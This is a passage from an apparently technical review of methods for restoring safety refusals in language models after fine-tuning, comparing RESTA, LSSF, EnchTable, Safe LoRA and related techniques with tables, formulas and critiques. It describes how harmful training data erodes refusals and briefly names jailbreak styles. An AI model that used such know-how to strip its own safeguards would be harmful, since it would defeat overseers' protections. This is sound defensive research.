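| Steering only | 79.6% | 49.8% | 88.1% |
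| Largest 10% and steering | 37.7% | 15.6% | 51.5% |

Steering did little by itself but helped after the edit to the weights. Trimming the vector made a large difference only for LlamaMath, which comes from the RESTA experiments and therefore descends from Llama-2-7b-Chat. Llama-2-7b-Chat had a rate of 19.8% in the same test, and subtracting the trimmed vector returned LlamaMath to almost exactly that rate. The other two models still complied with over a third of the prompts after both steps.

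The absolute rates are hard to compare with those in other studies. Hazra and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 42.4% for the original Llama-2-7b-Chat on HEx-PHI, where Qi and colleagues had found 0.3%. Differences in prompts or the judge's standards could easily explain the gap, so only the changes within one study are informative.

Unlike the studies of RESTA and averaging, this one measured over-refusal, using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The refusal rate on these prompts fell from 6.1% to 2.6% for WizardMath and from 10.4% to 7.4% for LlamaMath, so the extra safety did not come from refusing more of everything. Accuracy in school mathematics fell by about one point in each model. Steering complicates deployment because the software has to apply it whenever the model runs, whereas a change to the weights needs no special software.

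### After harmful fine-tuning

All the results so far concern models whose training data was harmless. Harmful data does more damage, and RESTA's published settings barely repair it. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, mixed up to 1,500 harmful examples into five ordinary datasets, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on each with LoRA, and applied RESTA. The original model had answered none of their 700 harmful test questions. The table shows the harmful rate with all 1,500 examples in the mix:

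| Task | Before repair | RESTA, published settings | RESTA, stronger vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 59.6% | 56.4% | 0.3% |
| Detecting AI-written abstracts | 56.4% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| Writing shell commands | 62.0% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| Summarising conversations | 40.6% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Detecting toxic prompts | 58.9% | 56.9% | 0.0% |

RESTA recovered only 2% to 5% of the lost safety with the published settings. In terms of the derivation, the harmful examples had made λ much larger, while the correction γS stayed the same. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the misaligned copy harder and let more of its weights change, which produced a stronger safety vector. Adding this vector reduced harmful answers to almost zero.

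The stronger vector badly hurt performance on three of the five tasks: detecting AI-written abstracts, writing shell commands and detecting toxic prompts. Yang and colleagues blame the number of weights that RESTA changes. Overshooting may also have contributed, since they used the strong vector on lightly damaged models as well as severely damaged ones.

Safety can be restored after harmful fine-tuning without a large loss of task performance. Yang and colleagues' own method does this by copying selected weights back from the aligned model. It compares how the two models represent harmful prompts internally, finds the weights that would most reduce the difference if restored, and resets 0.2% of the weights in each round. It stops if task performance drops too far. Across 125 fine-tuned versions of five models, some trained only on harmless data, the average harmful rate fell from 33.3% to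 1.7% and task performance fell by 2.9%. The procedure took about 80 minutes for a 7B model, or 47 with a faster implementation.

They also tried steering without changing the weights. In one badly damaged model, this cut the harmful rate from 56.4% to 20.1% but lowered task performance from 94.3% to 86.6%. A stronger version cut the harmful rate to 3.4% but lowered task performance to 74.3%. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Hazra and colleagues tested their repairs on models fine-tuned with harmful data, so the good results for averaging and Safety Arithmetic may not carry over to those models.

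RESTA has also performed poorly on Llama 3.1. Later methods try to keep the useful part of a safety vector and remove the part that damages other abilities. *LSSF* (2026), for example, starts from a misaligned copy as RESTA does, but adds only a low-rank component of the vector.

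## Removing the parts of a safety vector that harm capability

A safety vector also includes the side effects of the harmful training, so adding it to a fine-tuned model can damage abilities unrelated to safety.

*LSSF* reports a severe case. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three tasks: sorting news articles into four topics, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into ten, and answering medical questions in Chinese. They trained LoRA adapters for the two sorting tasks and all the weights for the medical one, then repaired each model with RESTA. The scores below are accuracy for the sorting tasks and BLEU for the medical one. BLEU measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

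| Model | Task | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, RESTA | AdvBench refusals, fine-tuned | AdvBench refusals, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | 91% | 92% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yahoo Answers | 68% | 63% | 20% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medical | 0.44 | 0.34 | 21% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 86% | 69% | 4% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yahoo Answers | 63% | 25% | 4% | 33% |
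| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 0.44 | 0.18 | 11% | 91% |

RESTA worked well for Qwen on sorting tasks. On Yahoo Answers, however, it cut Llama's accuracy by more than half, and the repaired model still complied with two thirds of AdvBench's harmful prompts.

Refusals were so rare before the repair because the team had mixed harmful examples, apparently 500, into the 50,000 task examples. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which the team also used to train the misaligned copy. The safety vector therefore closely matched the damage, which makes its failure on Llama more surprising.

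### Why plain addition may have failed

The coefficient is one likely cause. The team gave the fine-tuned model F, the aligned model A and the misaligned copy U weights of 1, 1 and −1, which amounts to a coefficient of 1:

F + A − U = F + 1 × (A − U)

Bhardwaj and colleagues used a strength of 0.5, although Llama 2 tolerated values up to about 1. Full strength severely damaged the medical model in SafeTune, so too much strength could explain both of Llama 3.1's problems on Yahoo Answers. Strengths are also hard to compare between papers, because a vector's length depends on how heavily the misaligned copy was trained.

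RESTA caused no such collapse when Han and Takahashi added one vector, with a coefficient of 0.5, to eight public derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100, just above the aligned original's 55.8, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Their general ability score fell from 7.3 to 6.8, but even the original scored only 16.9, so the test could hardly have revealed serious damage.

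The coefficient doesn't fully explain the damage. Qwen tolerated the same value, and the medical version of Llama recovered most of its refusals with it, though its answers got much worse. The LSSF paper did not test a smaller coefficient for RESTA, so its comparison shows that full-strength addition can ruin Llama 3.1, not that a carefully tuned RESTA would.

Their explanation is that the vector combines a component that restores refusals with another that suppresses general ability. If so, lowering the coefficient recovers ability only by weakening refusals, and it would be better to filter out the harmful component before adding the vector.

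### How LSSF filters the vector

LSSF stands for "low-rank safety subspace fusion". A subspace here is a limited set of directions in which a layer's output can vary. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) had already proposed merging models in this way. LSSF uses the aligned model's activity on harmful prompts to choose the directions:

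1. Compute a safety vector as in RESTA, using 500 harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. Give the aligned model 128 other harmful prompts and collect its refusals.
3. Run these prompts and refusals through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, record the inputs X and compute the outputs Z = WX. Rescale each column of Z to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by how much of its content they account for: Z ≈ USVᵀ. The columns of U are the output directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in S, give their importance.
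5. Keep the first r directions and project the safety vector onto them.
6. Add the projected vector to the fine-tuned model.

The number r differs from one weight matrix to the next. LSSF sets it by singular value entropy, which adapts Shannon's measure of information. Each direction's share of the total is

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

and the entropy of the first r directions is

H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

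LSSF keeps the smallest r for which H_r / H_n exceeds a threshold η, such as 0.9. Suppose a matrix has four directions with shares of 0.70, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.02. The first two hold 92% of the total but only 70% of the entropy. Adding the third brings the entropy to 91%, so LSSF keeps three. The entropy rule keeps more of the minor directions than a 90% cut-off on the shares, which would keep only two here.

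With U_r for the directions kept, S for the safety vector's entries in that matrix and γ for the coefficient, the repair is

P = U_rU_rᵀ, and new weights = F + γPS

In the earlier two-weight example, the safety vector was (0.2, −0.2). Suppose the two weights feed a layer's two outputs from a single input, and LSSF keeps only the direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the safety vector onto this direction gives (0.224, −0.168), and LSSF discards the remainder, (−0.024, −0.032).

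LSSF can also strengthen the leading directions. It multiplies each one by a weight

wᵢ = 1 + (w₁ − 1)(σᵢ − σ_r)/(σ₁ − σ_r)

which declines from w₁ for the first direction to 1 for the last. The weighted directions appear twice in the projection, so a w₁ of 1.5 multiplies the leading part of the vector by 2.25. Unless γ is small, LSSF therefore changes the model more than full-strength RESTA does in the leading directions, and a gentler dose can't be the whole reason it does less harm.

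### LSSF's results

The team also compared LSSF with two methods that protect safety during fine-tuning. VLGuard mixes safe examples into the training data. Lisa alternates between task data and safety data and limits how far the weights can move. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Yahoo Answers:

| Method | Accuracy | AdvBench refusals | HarmfulQA refusals | CATQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
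| Fine-tuning only | 63% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| VLGuard | 64% | 87% | 51% | 15% |
| Lisa | 45% | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| RESTA, coefficient 1 | 25% | 33% | 86% | 62% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Across both models and all three tasks, LSSF brought refusals to between 93% and 100%. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the fine-tuned model's, and the medical BLEU score fell from 0.44 to 0.42. LSSF also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters.

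A second experiment tests the filter more directly. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on JailJudge, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and took the difference from the original as the safety vector. The safety-trained model, which is the original plus the whole vector, lost far more general ability than the original plus the filtered vector:

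| Model | AdvBench refusals | Jailbreak refusals | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 81% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| With the whole vector | 98% | 92% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 81.0% |
| With the filtered vector | 98% | 92% | 68.5% | 81.9% | 84.5% |

The filter removed the damage and kept all of the safety gain. DARE, which drops random entries and rescales the rest, barely helped. BBH stayed at 20.0%, and IFEval recovered only to 45.9%. The unfiltered vector hardly affected mathematics and left MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, unchanged, so it seems to have disrupted how the model answers more than what it knows.

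It is less clear why the filter works. The paper gives a proof that the leading directions contain the safety component and exclude the part that suppresses general ability. But the proof assumes that this part contributes little to the layer's main activity, which is the point in question. A layer that processes a harmful prompt also handles its grammar, vocabulary and subject, and the calibration set has no harmless prompts to help separate this activity from refusal. Researchers also disagree about whether refusals have separate directions. A more modest explanation is that the filter removes changes along directions the layer rarely uses, where they might disrupt later layers.

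The method needs little calibration data. It did as well with 64 prompts as with 128, and nearly as well with 32, but with 16, accuracy on Yahoo Answers fell from 64% to 54%. The threshold η matters more. On the medical task, refusals approached 100% only once η passed about 0.8.

### The missing test for over-refusal

The LSSF paper does not test for over-refusal, but its repaired models may refuse too much. The repaired Yahoo Answers model refused all AdvBench prompts, while the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 87%, giving a recovery fraction of about 116%. Good scores on sorting questions don't rule out over-refusal, because few of those questions look dangerous.

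The original Llama already refuses many harmless requests. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each refused 8.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. On the paper's own, harder test, Llama refused 48.1% and Qwen 22.8%.

The refusal rates in the LSSF experiments actually measure how often responses were safe, because the judge, Llama Guard 3, only labels a response safe or unsafe. An evasive or meaningless answer can therefore count as a refusal. Testing harmless prompts with the same judge would not have revealed over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that refusing a harmless request is safe content, so Llama Guard 3 would correctly label it "safe".

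### EnchTable's linear safety vector

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, try to keep unwanted changes out of the vector from the start. They train the misaligned copy under a constraint based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′ and starting weights θ₀, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ ∇f(x′; θ₀)

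where ∇f lists how fast the output f changes as each weight changes. Ordinary training alters these rates as it goes along. EnchTable holds them at their starting values by replacing the network with its linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ ∇f(x; θ₀)

Wu and colleagues start from an aligned model, which they call the surrogate, and train a linear approximation of it on 1,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails to get the misaligned copy. They use a linear approximation because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task vectors interfere less in a linear network. But the model that receives the vector is an ordinary nonlinear network, so the theory doesn't guarantee the same benefit there.

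Before adding the vector, EnchTable scales it twice. The first step sets its overall length relative to the fine-tuning update, which EnchTable measures from the pretrained base model:

α = β × length of fine-tuning update / length of safety vector

With the default β of 0.1, the scaled vector is a tenth as long as the update. The update's length is only a crude guide to how much safety needs restoring, because a short update can harm refusals more than a long one.

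The second step shrinks the vector in layers where it overlaps with the fine-tuning update. For each layer, EnchTable decomposes both into singular vectors, keeps the leading half of each set, and places the two sets side by side in matrices U and V, with their singular values in Σ. The interference score and the final weights are

s = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

new weights = fine-tuned weights + α × e⁻ˢ × safety vector

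where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If the two sets of directions are perpendicular, UᵀU and VᵀV equal I, the score is 0 and the layer receives the full α. A score of 1 cuts this to 37%, and a score of 3 to 5%. EnchTable shrinks everything in a layer equally, while LSSF removes some directions and keeps others.

### EnchTable compared with plain addition

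Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on three public derivatives of Llama 3 8B, for programming, mathematics and medicine, and on programming models from the Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on code with LoRA. The table shows results for the version of EnchTable that changes only the attention layers, because they used that version on every model. Unsafe rates are averages over four sets of harmful prompts. The medical averages are recalculated from the individual results, because the paper's averages don't match them.

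| Model | Unsafe: fine-tuned | Unsafe: RESTA | Unsafe: EnchTable | Task: fine-tuned | Task: RESTA | Task: EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 10.9% | 23.5% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3, programming (LoRA) | 27.3% | 27.6% | 5.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
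| Qwen2.5, programming | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Mistral, programming | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

EnchTable's clearest advantages are in mathematics and medicine. RESTA lowered the mathematics model's score by 15 points and made the medical model both less safe and less accurate. Changing only the middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, worked even better on the three Llama derivatives. With this change, the medical model kept its full 73.8% accuracy and had an unsafe rate of 0.2%.

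Part of the difference comes from the strength chosen for RESTA's vector. On Mistral and the LoRA model, RESTA changed neither safety nor task performance by more than a fraction of a point, so its vector was almost certainly too weak there. Wu and colleagues don't give the coefficient they used. A fairer comparison would have tuned RESTA's coefficient for each model, since EnchTable adjusts its strength automatically.

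An experiment on the Llama programming model shows how much strength matters:

| Version of EnchTable | Unsafe rate | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear training, no scaling | 80.6% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary training, with scaling | 63.7% | 57.7% |
| Linear training, with scaling | 2.9% | 63.2% |

The linear vector had no effect without scaling. It was evidently too short, so scaling must have lengthened it, although Wu and colleagues present scaling as a way of limiting interference. Linear training seems to improve the vector's direction, because an ordinary vector scaled by the same rule did far worse on both measures. Wu and colleagues did not test the two scaling steps separately, so it is unknown how much the layer-by-layer score contributed.

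The default strength also sits in a narrow range. On the same model, the unsafe rate was at or below the 3.0% of Llama 3 8B Instruct only for β between about 0.10 and 0.14. The rate was lowest near 0.12 and rose at higher values, while programming scores fell steadily as β increased. The conference committee that accepted the paper warned that tuning such settings could add substantial overhead.

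Like the LSSF team, Wu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, even though their repaired models were often safer than Llama 3 8B Instruct. On jailbreaks that use role play, slang or misspellings, the repaired models gave unsafe answers less than 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 60% for the Instruct model. They remained weaker against prompts that misrepresent the purpose of a request, giving unsafe answers 25% to 45% of the time.

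### Choosing layers and retuning them

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou et al., 2026) uses some data from each new task to set the strength of the vector. The method first damages the safety of a copy of an aligned model, then trains a LoRA adapter that makes the copy imitate the original's responses to harmful prompts. The training also includes harmless examples to discourage the adapter from reducing general ability.

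SafeGene then keeps the adapter only in layers that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Each layer's score is m_h − g × m_b, where m_h and m_b are its average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and g is a constant that sets the penalty for activity on harmless prompts. SafeGene discards layers with a score of zero or less and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. For each new fine-tuned model, it learns one coefficient per remaining layer from a few examples. The coefficients start at 1, and penalties keep the useful ones near 1 and push the others towards zero.

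Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models and four tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate by 7.7 points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5, with almost no change in task accuracy. The rate fell most for Qwen2.5 1.5B, by 17.5 to 26.0 points, and least for Llama 3 8B, by 2.8 to 7.7. Llama had lost little safety in fine-tuning, so there was less to recover. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's average attack success rate was 36.7% originally, 44.8% after fine-tuning and 37.0% after the repair, so SafeGene reversed 96% of the increase. The repaired model was about as safe as the original, which was not very safe according to this paper's judge.

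### What each method needs

All these methods need the weights of an aligned model and harmful examples, but none needs the data from the original fine-tuning run. The table gives the amounts used in the main experiments:

| Requirement | RESTA | LSSF | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned weights | Model before fine-tuning | Model before fine-tuning | Aligned model with the same architecture |
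| Other weights | None | None | Pretrained base model |
| Harmful questions with harmful answers | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Calibration prompts | None | 128 harmful prompts with refusals | None |
| Work for each new fine-tuned model | Addition | Addition | Decomposition of each layer, then addition |

EnchTable needs an aligned model as its surrogate. When Wu and colleagues used a base model, the repaired programming model still gave unsafe answers 72.7% of the time, presumably because a base model has few refusals for harmful training to remove. SafeGene also needs harmless examples and a small set of safety examples for each new model.

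Wu and colleagues ran EnchTable on a single H800 graphics processor. Its 80 gigabytes of memory was too little to cover all the feed-forward layers, so they left out the first 12 and the last 12. The repair took 395 seconds, while preference training on four H800s took about two and a half hours with LoRA and five hours with all weights. The repaired model was also much safer than either preference-trained model, but the preference training used 20,000 general examples, which makes it a weak safety baseline. The LSSF team used eight A100 processors for fine-tuning and gave no time for the repair.

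Someone who has made a misaligned copy for RESTA can reuse it for LSSF. The extra work is one calibration run and one decomposition per weight matrix, and the resulting filtered vector can serve every model fine-tuned from the same aligned original.

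## Projecting the fine-tuning update instead of adding a vector

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repairs a fine-tuned model by editing the fine-tuning update itself rather than adding a vector to the weights. It needs only the aligned model and its base model, with no harmful examples, calibration prompts or misaligned copy. Hsu, Lin and colleagues assume that the difference between the aligned and base models contains the directions that matter for safety. On this view, an update that strays from those directions weakens refusals, and projecting it back onto them should restore safety.

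### The procedure

Safe LoRA treats each adapted weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the aligned model's. The result, V, is the part of the chat vector that belongs to this matrix.
2. Build a square matrix C from V.
3. Multiply the fine-tuning update ΔW by C.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each as one long list of numbers.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave ΔW alone.

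An alternative to setting a threshold is to replace a fixed number of updates, starting with those that have the lowest cosines. The method also works after full fine-tuning, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the aligned one.

The standard formula for projecting onto the directions that V's columns span is

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Computing the inverse is slow, so Hsu and colleagues use a faster alternative in their main experiments:

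C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. On an H100 graphics processor, the exact matrix took 2.17 seconds to compute and the fast one took 0.009.

### What the two matrices do to an update

The fast matrix behaves very differently from the exact one, although Hsu and colleagues present it as an approximation. The following calculations do not appear in their paper.

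Suppose V is diagonal, with entries 0.2 and 0.1, written diag(0.2, 0.1). Then VᵀV = diag(0.04, 0.01), and the exact matrix is

diag(0.04/0.04, 0.01/0.01) = diag(1, 1)

This is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The same happens for any invertible V, because (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, which cancels the V and Vᵀ on either side. The projection can remove part of an update only if V's columns don't span the whole output space. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 7B are square, and training all of a model's weights almost always makes such a V invertible. The exact formula should therefore have no effect. The cosine would also always be 1, so no update would fall below the threshold.

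For the fast matrix, ‖V‖ = √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so

C = diag(0.04/0.224, 0.01/0.224) ≈ diag(0.179, 0.045)

If the update is diag(1, 1), the fast matrix replaces it with diag(0.179, 0.045), which is only 13% as long and has a cosine of 0.86 with the original. The fast matrix therefore keeps more of the update in the directions that alignment changed most, but it also shrinks the whole update. It isn't a true projection, because applying it a second time would shrink the update again.

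The fast matrix multiplies the part of an update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of V. If V is square and its singular values are all equal, this factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of V's entries. Alignment usually changes individual weights by well under 0.01, so less than 1% of the update would remain. Real singular values are uneven, and the leading directions keep more. But the factor cannot exceed the largest singular value, so replacing an update this way may nearly delete it.

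The cosine is also an imperfect sign of danger. It is low when an update mixes directions that C treats unequally, but an update can depart from the directions of alignment without mixing them. For example, an update of diag(0, 1) lies entirely in the direction that alignment changed less. The fast matrix shrinks it to diag(0, 0.045), which points the same way, so the cosine is 1 and Safe LoRA leaves the update alone.

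The published results for the exact matrix do not fit this algebra. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 had an average harmfulness score of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The exact matrix lowered it to 1.18 and the fast one to 1.06, but an identity matrix would have left it unchanged. Numerical error is one possible explanation. If V's largest singular value is 10,000 times its smallest, the ratio for VᵀV is 100 million, and single-precision arithmetic cannot reliably invert such a matrix. In that case, the software may have computed a matrix far from the identity.

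### Results after purely harmful training

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer, which makes 64 updates in Llama 2 7B. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". They measured the quality of general chat answers with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. For summaries, they used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference and is reported here as a percentage.

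| Model | Training data | Attack success: original | Attack success: fine-tuned | Attack success: Safe LoRA | Quality: original, fine-tuned, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 harmful examples | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% | 6.31, 4.54, 6.34 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 harmful examples | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% | 5.18, 5.85, 5.05 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 2 7B | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | 34%, 50.66%, 49.79% (ROUGE-1) |
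| Llama 3 8B | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | 28.66%, 49.37%, 49.04% (ROUGE-1) |
| Gemma | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | 32.38%, 49.95%, 46.49% (ROUGE-1) |
| Llama 2 7B | Summaries only | 3.03% | 9.70% | 3.94% | 34%, 49.57%, 50.96% (ROUGE-1) |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% | 6.31, 5.06, 5.62 (MT-Bench) |

For the test in the first row, Hsu and colleagues replaced all 64 updates, and the resulting model scored almost the same as the original. The attack success rates are identical, the harmfulness scores are 1.055 and 1.058, and the MT-Bench scores are 6.34 and 6.31. These results are consistent with a complete recovery, but they would have looked the same if the fast matrix had erased the whole adapter.

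Results on Llama 3 also hint that the projection shrinks the update to almost nothing. The harmful training happened to raise the model's MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.05, removing the improvement along with the harm. Hsu and colleagues also computed V from a model trained on a few harmful examples instead of the base model, and got very similar harmfulness scores. We would expect this similarity if both resulting matrices shrink updates to almost nothing, but not necessarily if they represent different sets of safety directions.

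A repair is useful only if it keeps some of what the adapter learned. Erasing an adapter that contains only harmful training is a good outcome, but the owner could achieve the same by discarding the adapter and going back to the aligned model.

### Results on mixed and harmless data

The third row of the table is a better test because the adapter had also learned a useful task. Hsu and colleagues mixed 1,000 examples of summarising conversations with the 100 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced only seven of the 64 updates. This recovered 86% of the lost safety and kept 95% of the improvement in summaries.

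The other 57 updates were unchanged, which explains why the summaries remained good. The result suggests that much of the harm depended on a few update matrices that the task did not need. Hsu and colleagues did not try deleting the same seven updates or replacing seven random ones, so the result does not show that projection was necessary.

Other models needed more changes or recovered less. Replacing about 35% of the updates in Llama 3 restored 72% of the lost safety. Gemma recovered 67%, and its summaries got worse by 3.5 points.

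Safe LoRA had to replace more updates when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data, replacing 18 updates in Llama 2 lowered the attack success rate from 66.67% to 8.79%. At 50%, replacing 34 updates lowered it from 80.91% to 10.30%. Summary quality stayed near 49% in both cases. An owner who doesn't know how much of the data was harmful would have to find the right number of updates by testing. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on 10% harmful data gave an attack success rate of 18.18% before repair, while the main experiment found 45.45% with almost the same proportion. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little without repeated runs.

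Safe LoRA also recovered 96% of the safety lost in training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, as measured by phrase matching. Phrase matching probably overstates the original damage. The fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 86.67% but an average harmfulness score of only 2.25, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase can't have been very harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score and found a rate of 16.1% after training the same model on Alpaca. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama 3 because Alpaca raised its attack success rate by only about 3 points at a suitable learning rate.

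### Sensitivity to the threshold

Safe LoRA looks less dependable in later tests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that had learned several tasks in turn, and also measures over-refusal, which Hsu and colleagues did not measure. For Llama, a threshold of 0.5 lowered attack success on HarmBench from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the 5.8% of the model before fine-tuning. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 11.1% to 43.7%. Some of that increase may be a return of the original model's tendency to refuse, but it is still a serious drawback for users.

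The same threshold failed on Mistral, where attack success rose from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate Mistral run, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. A threshold of 1 replaces practically every update, and deleting nearly all of the fine-tuning would also return attack success to about the original rate. Replacing only the ten updates with the lowest cosines had almost no effect on Llama, where attack success was 36.5%, and did not help Mistral.

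Safe LoRA also depends on the quality of the aligned model used to compute V, because a projection can restore little from a model with weak refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports poor results from repairing a Mistral 7B model with Mistral's own instruct version as the aligned model. When Zephyr 7B, another chat model from the Mistral family, was used instead, with thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95, safety scores on four sets of prompts rose from between 9 and 21 to between 24 and 31.

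V also represents safety imperfectly because, like any chat vector, it includes instruction following. LSSF instead chooses its directions from the model's activity on harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses harmful prompts, but applies its projection during fine-tuning so that the adapter has little effect on how the model processes them.

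### Safe Pruning LoRA

If the fast matrix nearly erases an update, deleting the update would be simpler. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safe Pruning LoRA*. Their method, SPLoRA, returns the selected matrices to their aligned weights and leaves the rest of the adapter in place.

SPLoRA also selects updates differently. For each one, it measures the distance d between ΔW and its projection, which is the length of ΔW − CΔW. It then calculates a score

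score = (largest d − smallest d) / IQR × (d − average d)

where IQR, the interquartile range, is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances. SPLoRA deletes the ten updates with the highest scores. However, the average, the range and the IQR are the same for every update in a model, so ranking updates by this score gives the same order as ranking them by d alone. The formula changes the scale of the scores but not which ten updates SPLoRA deletes.

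The choice of distance affects which layers are picked. A cosine ignores the length of an update, whereas d tends to be larger for longer updates. If the projection shrinks every update to almost nothing, d nearly equals the update's length, and SPLoRA deletes the largest updates. Ao and colleagues found that their method picked layers throughout the network, while the cosine mostly picked layers near the beginning and end.

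They mixed 1,000 examples of conversation summaries with 100 harmful ones, much as Hsu and colleagues had done. They also tested a version that replaces the ten selected updates with their projections instead of deleting them. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA's selection, projected | SPLoRA's selection, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
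| Llama 2 7B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 25.6% |

Projecting updates gave nearly the same rates as deleting them in all three Llama models, as expected if projection removes most of an update. But Ao and colleagues give only the exact formula for their projection matrix. If their software had computed it accurately for square, invertible matrices, every distance would have been zero and projecting would have changed nothing.

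Deleting ten updates did not noticeably harm task performance. Llama 2's ROUGE-1 score was 21.9% before fine-tuning, 31.0% after it, and 30.9% after the repair. The other three models scored slightly higher after the repair than before it.

Some of the paper's other results are hard to interpret. Deleting 20 updates in Llama 2 gave a higher attack success rate (8.6%) than deleting ten (6.9%), although deleting all of them would restore the original model and its rate of 5.2%. After harmless training on Alpaca, SPLoRA lowered attack success from 25.2% to 4.6%, but the paper also gives a harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1. Ao and colleagues also report that SPLoRA made the model about 12% faster, but merging the adapter into the model's weights would remove that benefit.

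### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's cosine to find suspicious updates but repair them in another way. They train a second adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers, starting from the same aligned model. Wherever the cosine of the task update falls below the threshold, they combine the two:

new update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update

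With α = 0.8, a selected matrix keeps 80% of its task update, probably far more than the fast projection would leave. The safety update is a safety vector of the kind SafeTune uses. SafeMERGE therefore shrinks the task update slightly, as averaging with the aligned model does, and adds a small multiple of a safety vector, but only in the selected matrices.

Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 safety examples and kept the safest resulting model, which an owner can reuse for every task. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. In that range, SafeMERGE altered 28 of 64 updates in Llama 2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

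The table shows results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Unsafe rates are for DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

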